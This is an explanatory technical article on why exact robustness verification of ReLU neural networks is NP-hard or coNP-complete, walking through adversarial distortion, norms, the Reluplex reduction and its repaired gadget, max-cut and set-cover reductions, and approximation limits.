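# Why exact verification of neural network robustness is hard, and what estimated scores such as CLEVER measure

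## Robustness as the distance to the nearest change of answer

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. The classifier is robust at that input if no small change to the input alters the class. Many well-trained networks are not robust. An attacker can often change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network assigns it to another class. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) describes such inputs as a significant obstacle to using neural networks in safety-critical systems.

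A network's robustness at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest one that gets a different answer. Computing this distance exactly is intractable in the worst case for ReLU networks, a widely used family, so researchers either prove bounds on it or estimate it. The best-known estimate is CLEVER, a score that *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed for classifiers of any design.

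### Class scores, ReLU units and activation patterns

A classifier with K classes computes K class scores, f₁(x), …, f_K(x), for each input x. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The input is a list of numbers. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 of them, a small colour photograph from CIFAR has 3,072, and an ImageNet photograph in the format Weng and colleagues used has 150,528.

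The network computes its scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and usually applies a simple function to each result before passing it on. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) also allows layers that apply no function, which is common for the last layer. A unit is on when its z is positive and off otherwise.

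An "on" unit passes z through unchanged, and an "off" unit outputs zero. The activation pattern at an input is the list of which units are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, every max disappears from the calculation, and the network becomes one linear formula, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A network with n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ patterns. Each pattern that occurs has its own region of input space, and the linear formula changes only at the borders between regions.

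### Measuring the size of a change

Calling a change "small" requires a way to measure its size. If δ is the list of changes to the individual numbers in the input, most papers measure its size with one of three norms. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), the l1 norm is 0.7, the l2 norm is 0.5 and the l-infinity norm is 0.4.

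In high dimensions, the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms of the same change can differ greatly. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, produces a change with an l-infinity norm of 0.1, an l2 norm of 2.8 and an l1 norm of 78.4. A robustness figure therefore means very little without its norm, and figures in different norms cannot be compared directly. None of the three norms matches human judgement of similarity especially well. Carlini and colleagues call the choice of measure a difficult question and would like to see more sophisticated measures, but like nearly everyone in the field, they keep to l1 and l-infinity for consistency with earlier work.

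For a chosen norm, the ball of radius r around an input is the set of all inputs within distance r of it. An l-infinity ball around an image contains every image in which no pixel differs by more than r.

### The margin and the minimum adversarial distortion

Let x₀ be the starting input, c the class that the network predicts there, and j some rival class. The margin is the difference between their scores:

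g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x)

The margin is positive at x₀ but may shrink as the input moves away. When it reaches zero, the rival's score ties with that of the original class, and the answer counts as changed. Counting a tie as a change is a convention. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is consistent with it, calling a network robust only if every rival's score stays strictly below that of the right class throughout the ball. With K classes there are K − 1 rivals, each with its own margin, and the answer changes as soon as any of these margins reaches zero.

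Weng and colleagues define the minimum adversarial distortion of x₀ as the size, in the chosen norm, of the smallest change that turns x₀ into an adversarial example. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such a change. Any change it finds is at least as large as the smallest one, so its size is an upper bound on the minimum distortion. A lower bound is a radius within which no adversarial example exists, and failing to find an example within a radius, even after many searches, does not prove that none exists there.

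Definitions differ slightly in which class they start from. Weng and colleagues use the class the network predicts, even if it is wrong. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses the correct label and requires the network to predict it for every image in an l-infinity ball. If the network misclassifies x₀, the textbook's property fails at distance zero, though the distance to a change of answer may still be large. Weng and colleagues avoid this discrepancy in their experiments by skipping misclassified images.

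### Two forms of the question

One can ask about robustness in two ways. The decision form fixes a radius r and asks whether the answer is constant within it, yes or no. The optimisation form asks for the largest radius within which the answer stays constant, which is the minimum adversarial distortion itself. (With ties counted as changes, the answer is constant within every radius below that number, and the number is the first radius at which constancy fails.)

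Bisection turns a method for the decision form into a method for the optimisation form. It works because a network whose answer is constant within radius r also has a constant answer within every smaller radius. The search starts with a radius known to be safe, such as 0, and one known to be unsafe, such as the distance to an adversarial example found by an attack. Each step runs the decision method at the midpoint, which becomes the new safe end if the network's answer is constant within that radius and the new unsafe end otherwise. This halves the gap, so a gap of 3 shrinks below 0.001 after 12 steps. Conversely, anyone who knows the minimum adversarial distortion can answer the decision question for any r by comparing the two numbers. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) accordingly treats the two forms as equally difficult, apart from the small amount of extra computation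 the search needs.

Carlini and colleagues used this procedure on a small MNIST network. At each distance they tested, they ran Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example lies within that distance or returns one. They set the safe end at 0 and the unsafe end at the distance of an example found by a strong existing attack, and they stopped when the gap was below 0.001. Starting with a closer example reduces the number of calls to Reluplex, each of which takes a lot of computation. Bisection also works with faster tests that err in only one direction, but it then gives a bound instead of the exact distance. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses one search with an attack to find an upper bound on the minimum distortion, and a separate search with a conservative proof method to find a lower bound.

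### A network with three neurons

A very small example shows all of this at work. Take a classifier with a single number x as its input, two classes and three ReLU units. Let the class scores be

f_c(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
f_j(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1)

so that the margin is

g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1).

The starting input is x = 0, where the scores are 2 and 0, so the margin is 2. Because the input is a single number, the distance from 0 to x is |x| in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms.

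Three units allow 2³ = 8 activation patterns, but these units are not independent. ReLU(x) is on only for positive x and ReLU(−x) only for negative x, so they are never on together. ReLU(x − 1) is on only for x above 1, so it is never on without ReLU(x). These two constraints eliminate four patterns. A fifth, with all three units off, occurs only at x = 0. Each of the remaining three patterns covers an interval of the line, on which the margin is a straight line that one can solve by hand.

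| Region | Units that are on | Margin | Where the formula equals zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | ReLU(−x) | 2 + x | x = −2, inside the region |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | ReLU(x) | 2 − x | x = 2, outside the region |
| x > 1 | ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) | 5 − 4x | x = 1.25, inside the region |

A zero of an expression counts only if it lies in the region where that expression describes the network. In the middle row, 2 − x is zero at x = 2, but by then the third unit has switched on and the expression no longer applies. The network's only zeros are at x = −2 and x = 1.25. The nearer one is 1.25 away from x = 0, so the minimum adversarial distortion at x = 0 is 1.25.

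Bisection narrows down the same distance without any algebra on the regions. At x = 3 the margin is −7, so 3 is an unsafe radius and the search can start with the bracket from 0 to 3. The answer to the decision question is no at 1.5, yes at 0.75, yes at 1.125, no at 1.3125, yes at 1.21875 and no at 1.265625. After these six questions, the distance must lie between 1.21875 and 1.265625.

An attack that searched only to the left would find the change at −2 and give an upper bound of 2, which is correct but 60 per cent larger than the true distance. Examining the network near x = 0 would not reveal the closer change on the right. The margin falls at a rate of 1 on both sides of the starting point, so extending those two lines would predict a change of answer at distance 2 in either direction. The third unit switches on only at x = 1, and then makes the margin fall four times as fast.

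### The steepest slope

What one would need to know, then, is how steep the margin gets anywhere nearby. The Lipschitz constant expresses this. A function h has Lipschitz constant L on a region if L is the smallest number for which

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of points x and y in the region, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them in the chosen norm. In words, L is the steepest slope that the function has anywhere in the region, and it limits how fast the margin can fall with distance.

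A local Lipschitz constant is defined over a stated ball around the input, and its value depends on that ball. For the three-neuron network at x = 0, the local Lipschitz constant of the margin is 1 for any ball of radius up to 1, because the margin has slopes of 1 and −1 there. It is 4 for any larger ball, even one that extends only slightly past x = 1.

With many inputs, the slope at a point comes from the gradient, the list of rates at which the function changes as each input changes alone. The way to reduce this list to one number depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the margin has gradient (3, −4) at some point. If both inputs may move by up to r, as in an l-infinity ball, the margin can change by 3r + 4r, so the slope is 7. If the sizes of the changes may total at most r, as in an l1 ball, the margin changes most when only the second input moves, and the slope is 4. For straight-line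 distance, the slope is √(3² + 4²) = 5. In general, when distance is measured in the l_p norm, the slope is the l_q norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Weng and colleagues use this rule. The Lipschitz constant on a convex region is then the largest such gradient norm in it. ReLU networks have no gradient at the borders between regions, where the function has a kink, but slopes taken in one direction at a time can be used there instead.

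### What it means for a problem to be NP-hard

A few lines of algebra were enough for the three-neuron network because it has only three regions to check. A network with 100 units may have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰, so checking every region does not scale. Whether a cleverer method could avoid the enumeration is a question for complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input.

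In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the everyday example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. But checking a proposed group is easy, because 300 people form 44,850 pairs and a computer can look them all up in an instant.

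The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows like a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³, and not like 2ⁿ. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, "Is there a group of k mutual friends in this network?" is in NP because a list of k names is evidence for a yes. Nobody knows of comparably short evidence for a no. The class coNP contains the problems for which every no has short, checkable evidence. Every problem in P is in both NP and coNP.

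A reduction is a fast procedure that converts any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, the problem of finding k people of whom no two are friends reduces to the problem of finding k mutual friends. If we relabel every pair of friends as strangers and every pair of strangers as friends, any group of mutual friends under the new labels is a group of strangers under the original ones. A fast method for finding mutual friends would therefore give a fast method for finding strangers. In general, reducing problem A to problem B shows that B is at least as hard as A, but not the converse.

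A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. The friends problem, with k as part of the input, is NP-complete. So are tens of thousands of other problems, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for all of them, so P would equal NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, as Basu and Sabin reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026).

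If a network's answer is not constant within r, an adversarial example proves it, and anyone can check the example by running the network on it. A claim that the answer is constant covers infinitely many inputs and has no such obvious proof. The usual question, "is the network's answer constant within r?", is therefore in coNP, while its opposite, "does an adversarial example exist within r?", is in NP. Bollig makes this distinction for a broad class of questions about ReLU networks, where deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete and deciding whether there is none is coNP-complete. Much of the literature calls both problems NP-complete, which makes little practical difference because an algorithm that settles either question also settles the other.

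The answer to the optimisation form is a number rather than yes or no, so strictly speaking the problem can be NP-hard but not NP-complete. Usage is loose here too, and sometimes leaves out a necessary condition. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) infers from the NP-completeness of verification that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the exact minimum adversarial distortion, which follows only if P and NP differ.

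NP-hardness results concern worst cases. If P and NP differ, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem is both correct and fast on every instance, but many instances may still be easy. For example, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other is hard in general, but it is easy if one of them has exactly 299 friends, because we can check each user with 299 friends to see whether those friends are all friends with each other. Fortnow's survey *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* describes how better algorithms, machine learning and faster hardware have made many NP-hard problems solvable in practice. A proof that verification is NP-hard therefore does not determine how long it will take to verify a particular trained network at a particular input.

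## Why verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved the standard hardness theorem for ReLU networks, which states that a problem broader than robustness is NP-complete. An instance of the problem consists of a ReLU network, a list of linear constraints on its inputs, and a list of linear constraints on its outputs. A linear constraint compares a weighted sum of variables with a constant, as in 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3. The question is whether some input satisfies all the input constraints while the network's output for that input satisfies all the output constraints.

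People who verify networks usually want to show that something never happens, so they write the unwanted behaviour into the output constraints. Katz and colleagues worked with networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One of their requirements is that when an intruder is much slower than the aircraft and at least about 55,948 feet away, the network's score for the advisory "clear of conflict" should never exceed 1,500. The input constraints describe the distance and both aircraft's speeds, and the output constraint is a score above 1,500. Any input that satisfies all these constraints is a violation, and the requirement holds if there is none.

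Checking robustness is a problem of the same form. An l-infinity ball of radius r around x₀ is two linear constraints per input number, a lower and an upper bound. "The margin is at most zero" is one linear constraint on the outputs. For the three-neuron network with r = 1.5, the constraints are −1.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 and f_c(x) − f_j(x) ≤ 0, and x = 1.3 satisfies them, since the margin there is 5 − 5.2 = −0.2. Each rival class needs a separate check.

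### Turning a logical formula into a network

Katz and colleagues prove NP-hardness by a reduction from 3-SAT, a problem already known to be NP-hard. An instance of 3-SAT is a logical formula whose variables can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true at once. Here is a small example with three variables and three clauses:

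(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c)

Setting a to true and both b and c to false satisfies the formula, because a makes the first clause true, "not b" makes the second true, and "not c" makes the third true.

The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. We assume for now that the inputs take only these two values. Three kinds of component, called gadgets in the literature, then reproduce the formula.

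The NOT gadget computes 1 − q, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

The OR gadget takes the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ of a clause's three literals and computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three literals are false, the sum is 0 and the gadget outputs 1 − 1 = 0. If exactly one is true, the sum is 1 and the output is 1 − 0 = 1. If two or three are true, the expression inside the max is negative, so the max is 0 and the output is again 1. So far, the construction needs a ReLU only here, because a plain sum would count the true literals, and a clause with three of them could then make up for a clause with none.

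The AND gadget adds up the outputs of all the OR gadgets. With m clauses, the total y is at most m and equals m only if every clause is true, so the output constraint is y = m.

For the example formula, absorbing the NOT gadgets into the OR gadgets gives three clause outputs:

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
y₂ = 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)
y₃ = 1 − ReLU(a + c − b − 1)

The table shows what they produce at three inputs.

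| Input (a, b, c) | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Total y | Is y = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no |
| (½, ½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | yes |

The first row is the satisfying assignment found above. In the second row, a and b are true and c is false, so the second clause is false and the total drops to 2. So far the network works as intended, and it is easy to build because it needs only one ReLU per clause, with simple weights. If inputs could only be 0 or 1, a fast method for the network question would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

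The difficulty in the third row arises because network inputs are real numbers, and linear constraints can restrict an input to the interval from 0 to 1 but not to the two endpoints. When every variable is ½, every literal is also ½, because 1 − ½ = ½. Each clause then sums to 1.5, which is more than the OR gadget needs, so every clause output is 1, whatever the formula. For example, the formula over a, b and c that contains all eight possible clauses, one for each way of negating the three variables, is unsatisfiable because each assignment makes exactly one clause false. The network's total is therefore 7 at every input made of zeros and ones, but it is 8 at (½, ½, ½). The answer to the network question would be yes even though the formula is unsatisfiable.

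### The gadget that excludes nothing

Katz and colleagues knew that they had to keep the inputs away from the middle of the interval. They proposed to restrict each input x to [0, 1] and to add, for a very small number ε, a gadget that computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

with the further constraint that its output lie between 0 and ε. The intention was that only values within ε of 0 or within ε of 1 should pass. The rest of the argument allows for the small inaccuracy. If inputs are only nearly 0 or 1, a false clause can contribute up to 3ε to the total, so a formula with one false clause reaches at most m − 1 + 3ε. They relax the condition y = m to y ≥ m(1 − ε), and the two cases stay apart as long as ε is below 1/(m + 3).

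*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) pointed out that the gadget does not restrict x as intended. Its output is ε at x = 0 and x = 1, falls as x moves inward, and is 0 in the middle, so an upper limit of ε excludes nothing. The paper gives x = 2ε as a counterexample and adds that all of [0, 1] satisfies the constraint for every ε up to ½. Combined with the third row of the table, this invalidates the published proof, because the input with every variable at ½ meets all the constraints for every formula, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

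Their replacement is

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

with the constraint z = 0. The two max terms add up to |x − ½|, the distance from x to ½, so z is zero exactly when that distance is ½, which means at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else on the real line. At x = ½ the gadget gives −½, and at x = 2 it gives 1. Even the restriction to [0, 1] becomes unnecessary.

With ε = ½, the original gadget computes exactly the two max terms of the new one, so the repair changes only the condition on the gadget's output, from "at most ½" to "equal to ½".

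With the new gadget, the reduction works in both directions. A satisfying assignment, written as zeros and ones, gives z = 0 for every variable and a total of m. Any input that meets these constraints consists of zeros and ones, and reading them as truth values gives a satisfying assignment. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with 2n + m ReLU units, and building it takes time proportional to the length of the formula. The question about networks is therefore NP-hard.

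The NOT and AND gadgets compute their sums with plain units, which apply no activation function. Two ReLU units can replace each plain unit, because any number z equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) later proved NP-hardness directly for networks without plain units.

### A witness that may be too long to write down

NP-completeness also requires the problem to be in NP, so every yes answer must have short evidence that can be checked. Katz and colleagues use the input itself as evidence, which can be checked by running the network on it and seeing whether the constraints hold. Sälzer and Lange object that the input is a list of real numbers, which can need arbitrarily many digits, or infinitely many.

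Evidence counts as short only if its length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the instance, which includes the network's weights. Bollig measures a fraction's length by the number of binary digits in its numerator and denominator. In the three-neuron network with radius 1.5, every x from 1.25 to 1.5 is a valid answer-changing input. These include 1.3, which takes two digits, and √2, about 1.414, whose decimal expansion never ends. A proof of membership in NP has to show that whenever a valid input exists, one with a short description exists. The original proof doesn't show this.

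Sälzer and Lange avoid the question by using an activation pattern as the evidence instead of an input. The pattern has one binary digit per unit, which records whether the unit is on or off. With this information, each ReLU can be replaced by linear constraints. If a unit is on, its input z must satisfy z ≥ 0 and its output equals z. If it is off, z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. Combined with the original constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, these form a system of linear constraints, and linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether it has a solution.

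The three-neuron network shows how the check runs. The question is whether an answer-changing input exists within distance 1.5 of x = 0.

| Units on in the pattern | Constraints from the pattern and the ball | Margin at most zero | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(−x) | −1.5 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 2 + x ≤ 0, so x ≤ −2 | none |
| ReLU(x) | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 2 − x ≤ 0, so x ≥ 2 | none |
| ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) | 1 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 | 5 − 4x ≤ 0, so x ≥ 1.25 | 1.25 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 |

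The third pattern is valid evidence for a yes answer. Checking it means solving one linear program, without examining the other patterns. If an answer-changing input exists, the network's pattern at that input passes the check. Conversely, any solution to a pattern's linear program gives an answer-changing input.

Once the activation pattern is known, the rest of the check is easy, so the difficulty lies in choosing among up to 2ⁿ patterns. Sälzer and Lange note that when the number of ReLU units is fixed, trying every pattern takes only polynomial time.

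The adversarial example itself can also serve as evidence, provided it is chosen well. By a standard result in linear programming, if a list of linear constraints with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose number of digits is at most polynomial in the length of the list. Applying this to the constraints for the pattern of any valid input gives a valid input that is short enough to use as evidence.

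Sälzer and Lange say they question only the proofs and see no reason to doubt that the problem is NP-complete. They report that an extended version of the Reluplex paper, published in 2021 while theirs was in press, repairs the gadget in a slightly different way but leaves the argument about witnesses unchanged. They also find the same kind of flaw in a second hardness proof, given by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska in 2018.

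### From general constraints to robustness

The theorem so far allows arbitrary linear constraints. The repaired reduction relies on this, since it imposes one equation on the network's outputs for each variable of the formula and another for the total. In a robustness question, the inputs range over a ball and the only output condition is one inequality on the margin. This is a special case of the general problem, and special cases of hard problems can be easy, so proving that robustness verification is hard requires its own reduction.

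One simple reduction starts from a problem about graphs. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. The maximum cut is the largest size possible. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of size at least k is another standard NP-complete problem.

Give each vertex i a number x_i between 0 and 1 and consider the sum of |x_i − x_j| over all edges. A ReLU network can compute this sum with two units per edge, because

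|x_i − x_j| = ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i).

If every number is 0 or 1, the numbers divide the vertices into two groups. An edge contributes 1 when its ends lie in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the size of the cut. The largest sum over all inputs of zeros and ones is therefore the size of the maximum cut.

Inputs between 0 and 1, which broke the first version of the 3-SAT reduction, do no harm here, so no gadget is needed to exclude them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) explains why. If every number except x_i is held fixed, each term |x_i − x_j| is a V-shaped function of x_i. A sum of V-shaped functions is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, so its largest value on the interval from 0 to 1 is at one of the ends. Moving x_i to the better end cannot lower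 the sum. Doing this for each vertex in turn makes every number 0 or 1 without lowering the sum, so the maximum over the whole cube [0, 1]ⁿ equals the maximum cut.

For a triangle graph starting from (0.2, 0.6, 0.9), the sum is 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.4. Moving the first number to 0 raises the sum to 1.8, while moving it to 1 would lower the sum to 0.8. Moving the second number to 1 then raises the sum to 2. The sum stays at 2 whether the third number moves to 0 or 1. Choosing 0 gives (0, 1, 0), a cut that separates the second vertex from the other two.

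To turn this into a robustness question, build a classifier with two classes. The score of class c is the constant k − ½ and the score of class j is the sum over the edges, so the margin is

g(x) = k − ½ − Σ |x_i − x_j|.

The starting input is the centre of the cube, (½, …, ½). All the differences are zero there, so the margin is k − ½ and the classifier's answer is c. The l-infinity ball of radius ½ around the centre is the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. If the graph has a cut of size k or more, the corresponding input has a margin of −½ or less, so the answer changes within the ball. If every cut has size k − 1 or less, the sum never exceeds k − 1, so the margin is at least ½ throughout the ball. The classifier is therefore robust at the centre exactly when the graph has no cut of size k or more. Because of the ½ in the margin, the smallest margin in the ball is at least ½ away from zero in both cases,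 so it does not matter whether ties count as changes.

If the triangle's three numbers are p, q and s in increasing order, the differences are q − p, s − q and s − p, which add up to 2(s − p). In the cube, s − p is at most 1, so the maximum cut is 2. This makes it easy to compare a network that is not robust with one that is.

| k | Margin at the centre | Smallest margin in the ball | Minimum adversarial distortion | Robust within ½? |
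|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 | no |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | yes |

With k = 2, the input (1, 0, 0) has a sum of 2 and a margin of −0.5. The answer first changes closer to the centre, at (0.875, 0.125, 0.125), which is 0.375 away and has a sum of 1.5 and a margin of zero. With k = 3, an adversarial example would need a sum of 2.5, which no point of the cube reaches. The two networks have the same six ReLU units and weights and differ only in one constant.

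The distances in the table follow a rule that holds for every graph with at least one edge. The sum grows in proportion to the distance from the centre, so its maximum over an l-infinity ball of radius r is 2r times the maximum cut. The margin first reaches zero when this equals k − ½, so the minimum adversarial distortion is

(k − ½) / (2 × maximum cut).

Computing the exact distance for this network gives the maximum cut of the graph. For the triangle with k = 2, the distance of 0.375 gives a maximum cut of 1.5 / 0.75 = 2. The optimisation form of the robustness question is therefore also NP-hard, and the proof does not need bisection.

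The same equivalence holds for a ball of any radius r > 0 if the constant in the margin is 2r(k − ½) instead of k − ½. A radius of ½ would be very large for an image whose pixels range from 0 to 1, because it would allow a mid-grey image to be changed into any other image.

Verification is also hard for norms other than l-infinity, but the network may need an extra layer. In an l1 ball around the centre, a convex function such as this sum reaches its maximum at one of the 2n points where only one input changes, by the full radius, so the question is easy for this particular network. It becomes hard again if we add a first layer that clips every input to the range from 0 to 1 by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and choose a ball large enough to contain the cube, such as the l1 ball of radius n/2 or the l2 ball of radius √n/2. The rest of the network then receives only points of the cube, and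 can receive any of them. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) uses a layer of this type to extend the hardness result to every l_p norm.

In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) start from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose edge weights may be negative has a cut with positive total weight. They use this problem to show that, for any region of inputs that has an interior, it is hard to check that a network's output stays at or below a threshold.

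### Proving robustness and proving its absence

Deciding whether an adversarial example exists within r is NP-complete. It is NP-hard because the maximum-cut network gives a reduction from maximum cut, and it is in NP because an activation pattern is short evidence that an adversarial example exists. Deciding whether the network's answer is constant within r is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and every problem in coNP reduces to it.

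Wurm proves that classification robustness in the l-infinity norm is coNP-complete through a longer chain of reductions, from 3-SAT through the question of whether two networks compute the same function. The chain ends with a ball of infinite radius, which contains every possible input, while the maximum-cut network needs only a bounded ball. To prove membership in coNP, Wurm uses activation patterns as Sälzer and Lange do and covers the l1 and l-infinity norms, whose balls linear constraints can describe. For the l2 norm, whose ball is round, one can replace the linear program with a convex quadratic program that finds the nearest point to x₀ at which a given pattern has a margin of zero or less. Such programs can also be solved in polynomial time.

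Deciding whether a network has a violation takes as long as deciding whether it is robust. But a program that finds a violation can always give short evidence of it, however long the search took, whereas there may be no short evidence that a network is robust.

Because the robustness question is coNP-complete, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness unless NP = coNP. A short proof here is one of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. If every true claim of robustness had such a proof, the robustness question would be in NP, with the proofs as evidence for a yes. Every problem in coNP reduces to the robustness question, so every problem in coNP would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal.

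The statement covers every proof format, including those nobody has invented yet, that admits no proofs of false claims and whose proofs a computer can check in polynomial time. If NP and coNP differ, then for any such format and any polynomial p, there are networks, inputs and radii with a combined description of length s for which robustness holds but the shortest proof in that format is longer than p(s). Faster hardware or a better search does not help, because neither makes the shortest proof any shorter.

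The assumption that NP and coNP differ is somewhat stronger than the usual assumption that P and NP differ. It implies the usual one because, if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP question would also settle its negation, and NP would equal coNP. As far as anyone knows, P and NP might differ even if NP and coNP are equal. Verification would then still be intractable in the worst case, but every robust network would have a short proof of robustness that was hard to find. Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ.

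In the maximum-cut network, an adversarial example within the ball is a division of the vertices into two groups with at least k edges between them, which can be checked by counting those edges. Robustness means that none of the 2ⁿ assignments of vertices to the two groups reaches k. Checking every assignment would prove this, but the proof would be exponentially long. Reluplex has the same asymmetry. It splits the problem into cases by fixing units as on or off, and it needs only one case with a solution to establish a violation but must rule out every case to prove there is none.

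A robustness proof can be short even when the number of cases is large. For example, a graph made of 20 separate triangles, with k = 41, gives a network with 60 inputs and 120 ReLU units. The cube has 2⁶⁰ corners, about 10¹⁸, but proving robustness takes only a few lines. Each triangle contributes twice the gap between its largest and smallest number, which is at most 2, so the whole sum is at most 40 and the margin is at least 40.5 − 40 = 0.5. This proof is short because the triangles can be treated separately. The theorem implies that, if NP and coNP differ, no method of proof can be short for all graphs.

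## Which easier versions of the problem remain hard

The results so far concern exact answers for arbitrary ReLU networks. In practice, a weaker result might be enough, such as a distance that is correct to within a factor of two, or a method that works only on networks with few inputs. Most of these weaker results are also hard to obtain.

### Approximating the distance

Approximating the minimum adversarial distortion can also be hard. An algorithm approximates it within a factor of 2 if it always returns a radius that is at least half the true minimum and within which no adversarial example exists. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n in the l1 norm, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

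The proof is a reduction from set cover, which asks for the smallest number of sets, chosen from a list of d sets, that together contain all n elements. For the elements 1 to 4 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the answer is 2, because the first and last sets suffice. A greedy method, which repeatedly picks the set that contains the most uncovered elements, comes within a factor of about ln n of the smallest number. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP.

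The network has one input u_j for each set. All inputs start at 0, and raising u_j to 1 means choosing set j. With δ = 1/d, the network first computes

t_j = −ReLU(δ − u_j) + ReLU(u_j − 1 + δ),

which is −δ at u_j = 0, zero between δ and 1 − δ, and positive only above 1 − δ. For each element, the network then takes the largest t_j among the sets that contain it. Its output is the smallest of these values over all elements. ReLU units can compute such maxima and minima, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The output is positive exactly when the sets with inputs above 1 − δ cover every element. In this construction an input is adversarial only if the output is strictly positive, so a tie does not count as a change.

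In the example, δ is 1/3 and the output starts at −1/3. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 1/3, so there is an adversarial example at l1 distance 2. Any adversarial example must have at least two inputs above 2/3, so it is more than 4/3 away. In general, if the smallest cover has size k, the distance lies between (1 − 1/d)k and k. With many sets, these bounds are nearly equal, so a good approximation of the distance is also a good approximation of the size of the smallest cover.

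The theorem applies to attacks too. If a fast attack always found an adversarial example within α times the true minimum distance, dividing that example's distance by α would give a safe radius with ratio α.

For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. If a method guaranteed a ratio of 9.2 and returned a safe radius of 0.1, the true distance could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.92. This example only illustrates the scale, because the theorem is asymptotic. It limits how slowly the ratio can grow as networks grow, and implies nothing about networks of a particular size. Also, n in the proof is the number of elements to be covered rather than the number of neurons, and the network needs further units for the sets, the maxima and the minima. If the network has at most nᵏ units in total, the proof rules out a ratio of about 1/k times the logarithm of that total.

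A small change to the maximum-cut network rules out every fixed approximation ratio. The new network has a first layer that clips each input to within r of the centre, and its margin uses the constant 2r(k − ½). If the graph has a cut of size k or more, the answer changes within l-infinity distance r. If it has none, the margin would otherwise be at least r at every input, so the network also subtracts a unit that switches on only when the first input is a huge distance R from the centre, which makes the answer eventually change. The minimum adversarial distortion is then either at most r or at least R, and any algorithm with a guaranteed ratio below R/r would distinguish the two cases. Since R/r can be as large as we like, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the distance for every ReLU network to within any fixed factor, unless P = NP.

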